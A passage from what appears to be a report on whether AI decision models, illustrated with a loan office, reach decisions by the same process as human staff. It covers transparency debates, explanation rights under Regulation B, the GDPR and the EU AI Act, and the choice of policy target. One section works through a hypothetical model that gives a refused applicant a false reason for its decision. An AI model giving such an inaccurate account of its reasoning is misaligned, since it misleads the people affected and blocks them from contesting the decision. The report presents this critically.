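But these results are a weak argument for copying any particular person's weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even linear models with random weights outperform real judges. In comparisons Dawes later reported, random weights did almost as well as the psychologists' own weights on this kind of diagnosis. Most of the copies' advantage may come from adding up the right cues consistently, rather than from the particular weights.

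Averaging the 29 psychologists' ratings worked better than a typical copy, but it requires everyone to judge every case. Neither method removes an error that all the judges share. If everyone in the loan office overrates a long stay at one address, a copy of their average will too. Goldberg proposed his method only for situations without reliable data on outcomes. An office with such data can fit its formula to the outcomes instead of copying its judges.

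### Asking more of machines than of people

Another argument against examining a model's process is that nobody examines the staff's process as closely. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, call this a double standard. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing a loan, but these don't reveal the mental process behind the refusal, which may include an unconscious reaction to the applicant's clothes.

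Zerilli and colleagues use a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that we can explain behaviour by physics, by design or by beliefs and desires. If Mary's friends know that she is staying at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, they don't also want an account of her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think that explanations of algorithmic decisions should usually be of this everyday kind. They support a right to explanation, but they worry about demands for more technical transparency than human decision-makers can offer. One example is a British parliamentary committee's view that regulators should be able to require more transparent AI in medicine, law and finance even if it is less accurate.

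A Verfassungsblog post makes a related argument about official decisions. If an authority has to explain a decision in the same way whether or not it used AI, the authority remains fully responsible for the decision, and people can question it in ordinary language.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. For an engineer, the useful explanation is that the aircraft's stability system relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed. It doesn't help the engineer to hear, in everyday terms, that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to push the nose down. People can redesign an algorithm much more easily than a brain, and Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes them more responsible for what the algorithm does. They also mention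 that people's right to privacy could justify examining their thinking less closely.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, splits the argument into two premises and rejects it. The first premise is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people. The second is that, if so, nobody should be concerned that it isn't more transparent. Someone who accepts the first can still doubt the second. If clerks often give unreliable reasons, the office has grounds to test its clerks too, and their failings don't make the model's reasons any better.

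The loan office also has practical reasons to expect more of the model than of a clerk. It can test the model on thousands of edited files overnight, far more than a clerk could reasonably be asked to do. An odd pattern in the model's decisions also affects every applicant, not just the files one clerk handles.

Zerilli and colleagues' everyday standard is also stricter than it may seem. Günther and Kasirzadeh point out that, for Dennett, we may ascribe a belief to a system only if doing so helps predict its behaviour. "It refused her because of her missed payments" predicts that the system would have treated her differently without them. If that prediction is false, the explanation fails even by the everyday standard.

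### A right refusal with a false reason

The staff and the model both refuse applicant C, who has missed two payments and lived at the same address for a year. The staff give C a score of 1 and require 2 for approval. The model, which ignores missed payments, gives C 3.5 and requires 4. By the office's standard, the model made the right decision.

Suppose the model then writes to C, "We refused your application because you missed two payments." A clerk would have written the same. But if we delete the missed payments from the file, the staff's score rises to 3 and they approve, while the model's score stays at 3.5 and it still refuses. The explanation is therefore false for the decision C received, although it would be true if the staff's policy had been used.

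C responds to the letter by paying every bill on time for two years, then moves house and applies again. C is now in the same position as applicant E, with the same income, no missed payments and no time at the address. The staff would approve, but the model refuses again. The false reason also harms applicants who want to contest a refusal. If the missed payments were a mistake in the records, C could get them corrected, but that would not change the model's decision.

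In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. A lender may not simply say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

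One method the commentary suggests is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. For the model, these might be people who earn 3,000 euros and have lived at their address for two years, which gives a score of exactly 4. C has the same income but has lived at the address for only one year. The principal reason is therefore length of residence, which is one of the options on the regulation's sample form.

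The EU Court of Justice took a similar view in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The person has to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to explain to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For C, a truthful explanation would be that one more year at the address would have been enough.

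Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

It is less clear when people can start using this right. The Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for other high-risk systems. Article 86 depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, so refused borrowers may not be able to rely on it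 before December 2027.

These rules require a lender to give a true account of how it reached a decision. They do not require a model to weigh facts as the lender's staff once did. A bank could therefore comply while using a policy very different from its staff's, provided the policy was lawful and the bank knew what it was. The duty to explain is a reason to want faithful explanations, and process alignment is only one way to make the staff's usual reasons true of the model's decisions.

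### How people judge a procedure

People also care about how an authority treats them. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about the police and the courts. Their views of these authorities depended heavily on whether they thought the procedure had been fair, and less on whether they had won or lost. Their judgments of fairness depended partly on whether they could state their case and whether officials seemed neutral.

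Weller and Barkett cite this tradition to argue that an organisation should ask whether its model reaches decisions in the right way, as well as checking accuracy and differences between groups. But Tyler's findings concern procedures as people perceive them, and an applicant can't perceive cue weights, so C might be satisfied with a courteous letter that gives a false reason.

Tyler's findings are a better argument for a hearing. An applicant who can add facts to the file, and reach someone with the power to act on them, has more of what the respondents valued. The model also has to use the facts that the applicant is invited to correct, or the hearing is a sham.

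### Which policy should be the target?

So far this report has treated the staff's policy as the target. Weller and Barkett list three possible targets that may conflict: past practice, the organisation's stated commitments and current regulatory standards. An invented case shows how much the choice matters.

Suppose the staff used to calculate a score from income and missed payments, then subtract a point if the applicant was a woman. In 4% of all files, that point led them to reject a woman they would have approved if she had been a man. One model reproduces this practice exactly. Another follows the same policy but ignores the applicant's sex.

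| | Model that copies the practice | Model that ignores sex |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with past decisions | 100% | 96% |
| Weight cosine with past practice | 1 | 0.82 |
| Files refused because of the applicant's sex | 4% | 0% |

The first model scores higher on both agreement rate and weight cosine. The women whom only the second model approves count as its errors when the target is past practice, but rejecting them is the first model's error when the target is a lawful policy. More process alignment is therefore an improvement only if the target should be followed.

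Leaving sex out of the files might not be enough to fix this. If more women than men work part-time, a model trained on the old decisions can reproduce some of the penalty against women by counting part-time work against applicants. Language models may resist weighting protected attributes, as they seemed to in the credit study, but an office can't rely on that.

Weller and Barkett propose a benchmark that would score how faithfully models adopt documented institutional policies. They would like models to adopt legitimate policies and resist illegitimate ones, but a model would have to tell the two apart, which is difficult. A patient's sex, for example, is a proper cue for some diagnoses, and a model that refused to use it there would harm patients. Weller and Barkett also acknowledge that someone could use the same methods to align a model with an organisation's discriminatory policy.

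Written policy has the advantage that managers approved it and can defend it in public. But it rarely covers everything, and staff sometimes depart from it for good reasons, as some of the Scottish doctors did when they treated patients before the guidelines advised it. The law takes priority over both written policy and staff practice, but it leaves most of the policy open. For example, it forbids the penalty for women but doesn't specify how many missed payments should offset a thousand euros of income.

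A reasonable office would probably combine the three, treating the law as a set of limits and following the written policy where it is clear. Past decisions could fill the gaps, although the staff may disagree among themselves. The office could use policy capturing to estimate the weights in those decisions, and its managers could then accept or change each weight before anyone asks a model to follow it. Weller and Barkett distinguish between using their method for *calibration*, which brings a model closer to a legitimate target, and for an *audit*, which only shows how the model and the organisation weigh each cue. An audit is useful even if nobody wants to copy the organisation's policy.

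### Work that the labels leave out

Even when past practice was good, the recorded decisions may not capture it. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed how managers at a major American hospital evaluated five AI tools. Each tool had performed well on standard accuracy measures, which compared its answers with labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them in practice.

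The managers looked for the cause and began to question the labels. These recorded the experts' conclusions (their *know-what*) in cases that were often very uncertain. In their daily work, the experts handled this uncertainty with practices that the tools didn't include (their *know-how*). Similarly, a loan officer might phone an employer about a puzzling payslip before deciding. The archive would contain only the payslip and the approval, so a model trained on it would learn to approve puzzling payslips.

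This is evidence against relying on agreement with expert labels, but it doesn't refute the case for judging by results. The hospital discovered the problem by trying the tools out, as someone who favours judging by results would have recommended. Understanding how the experts worked then helped the managers see the risks and benefits of each tool.

### When matching decisions is enough

Whether an organisation can settle for matching decisions depends mainly on how much harm a wrong decision does, how stable conditions are, and whether anyone is entitled to an explanation.

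| Task | Harm from a wrong decision | Conditions | Duty to explain | Is matching past decisions enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarding letters to the right department | A day's delay | Stable until the next reorganisation | None | Yes, with a count of misdirected letters |
| Flagging possible duplicate invoices | A few minutes of checking, or an overpayment | Fairly stable | Little | Yes, if staff check the flags and a sample of the rest |
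| Reading medical scans | Possibly a missed disease | Differ between hospitals | The doctor explains the diagnosis | No, it needs tests against confirmed diagnoses at each hospital |
| Approving loans | A lost home or a bad debt | Change with rents and wages | Usually required by law | No, the lender has to know the cue weights and the threshold |
| Deciding claims for a state benefit | Loss of income | Change with the law | Required by law | No, each legal condition needs its own test |

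One serious problem is enough to rule out relying on output agreement. A refused borrower needs the true reason for the refusal, even if lending conditions never change. A model that reads scans needs new tests when it moves to another hospital because its accuracy can fall there, whether or not any patient asks how it works.

It also matters whether anyone can find out the right answer. A hospital can often confirm a diagnosis later, so it can accept a method it doesn't understand if the results are good. But no later event shows whether a trial was fair. A court that judges a model only by its results may be measuring little more than agreement with earlier judges, so it becomes much more important whether the model applies the legal conditions.

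The loan office could let the model approve applicants and send every intended refusal to a clerk, who would decide the case and write the letter. Applicant E would then get a loan after a short delay, and C would get a true reason. But the office would still have to check the approvals, because someone who earns 3,000 euros, has missed three payments and has lived at the same address for eight years scores 0 with the staff and 7 with the model.
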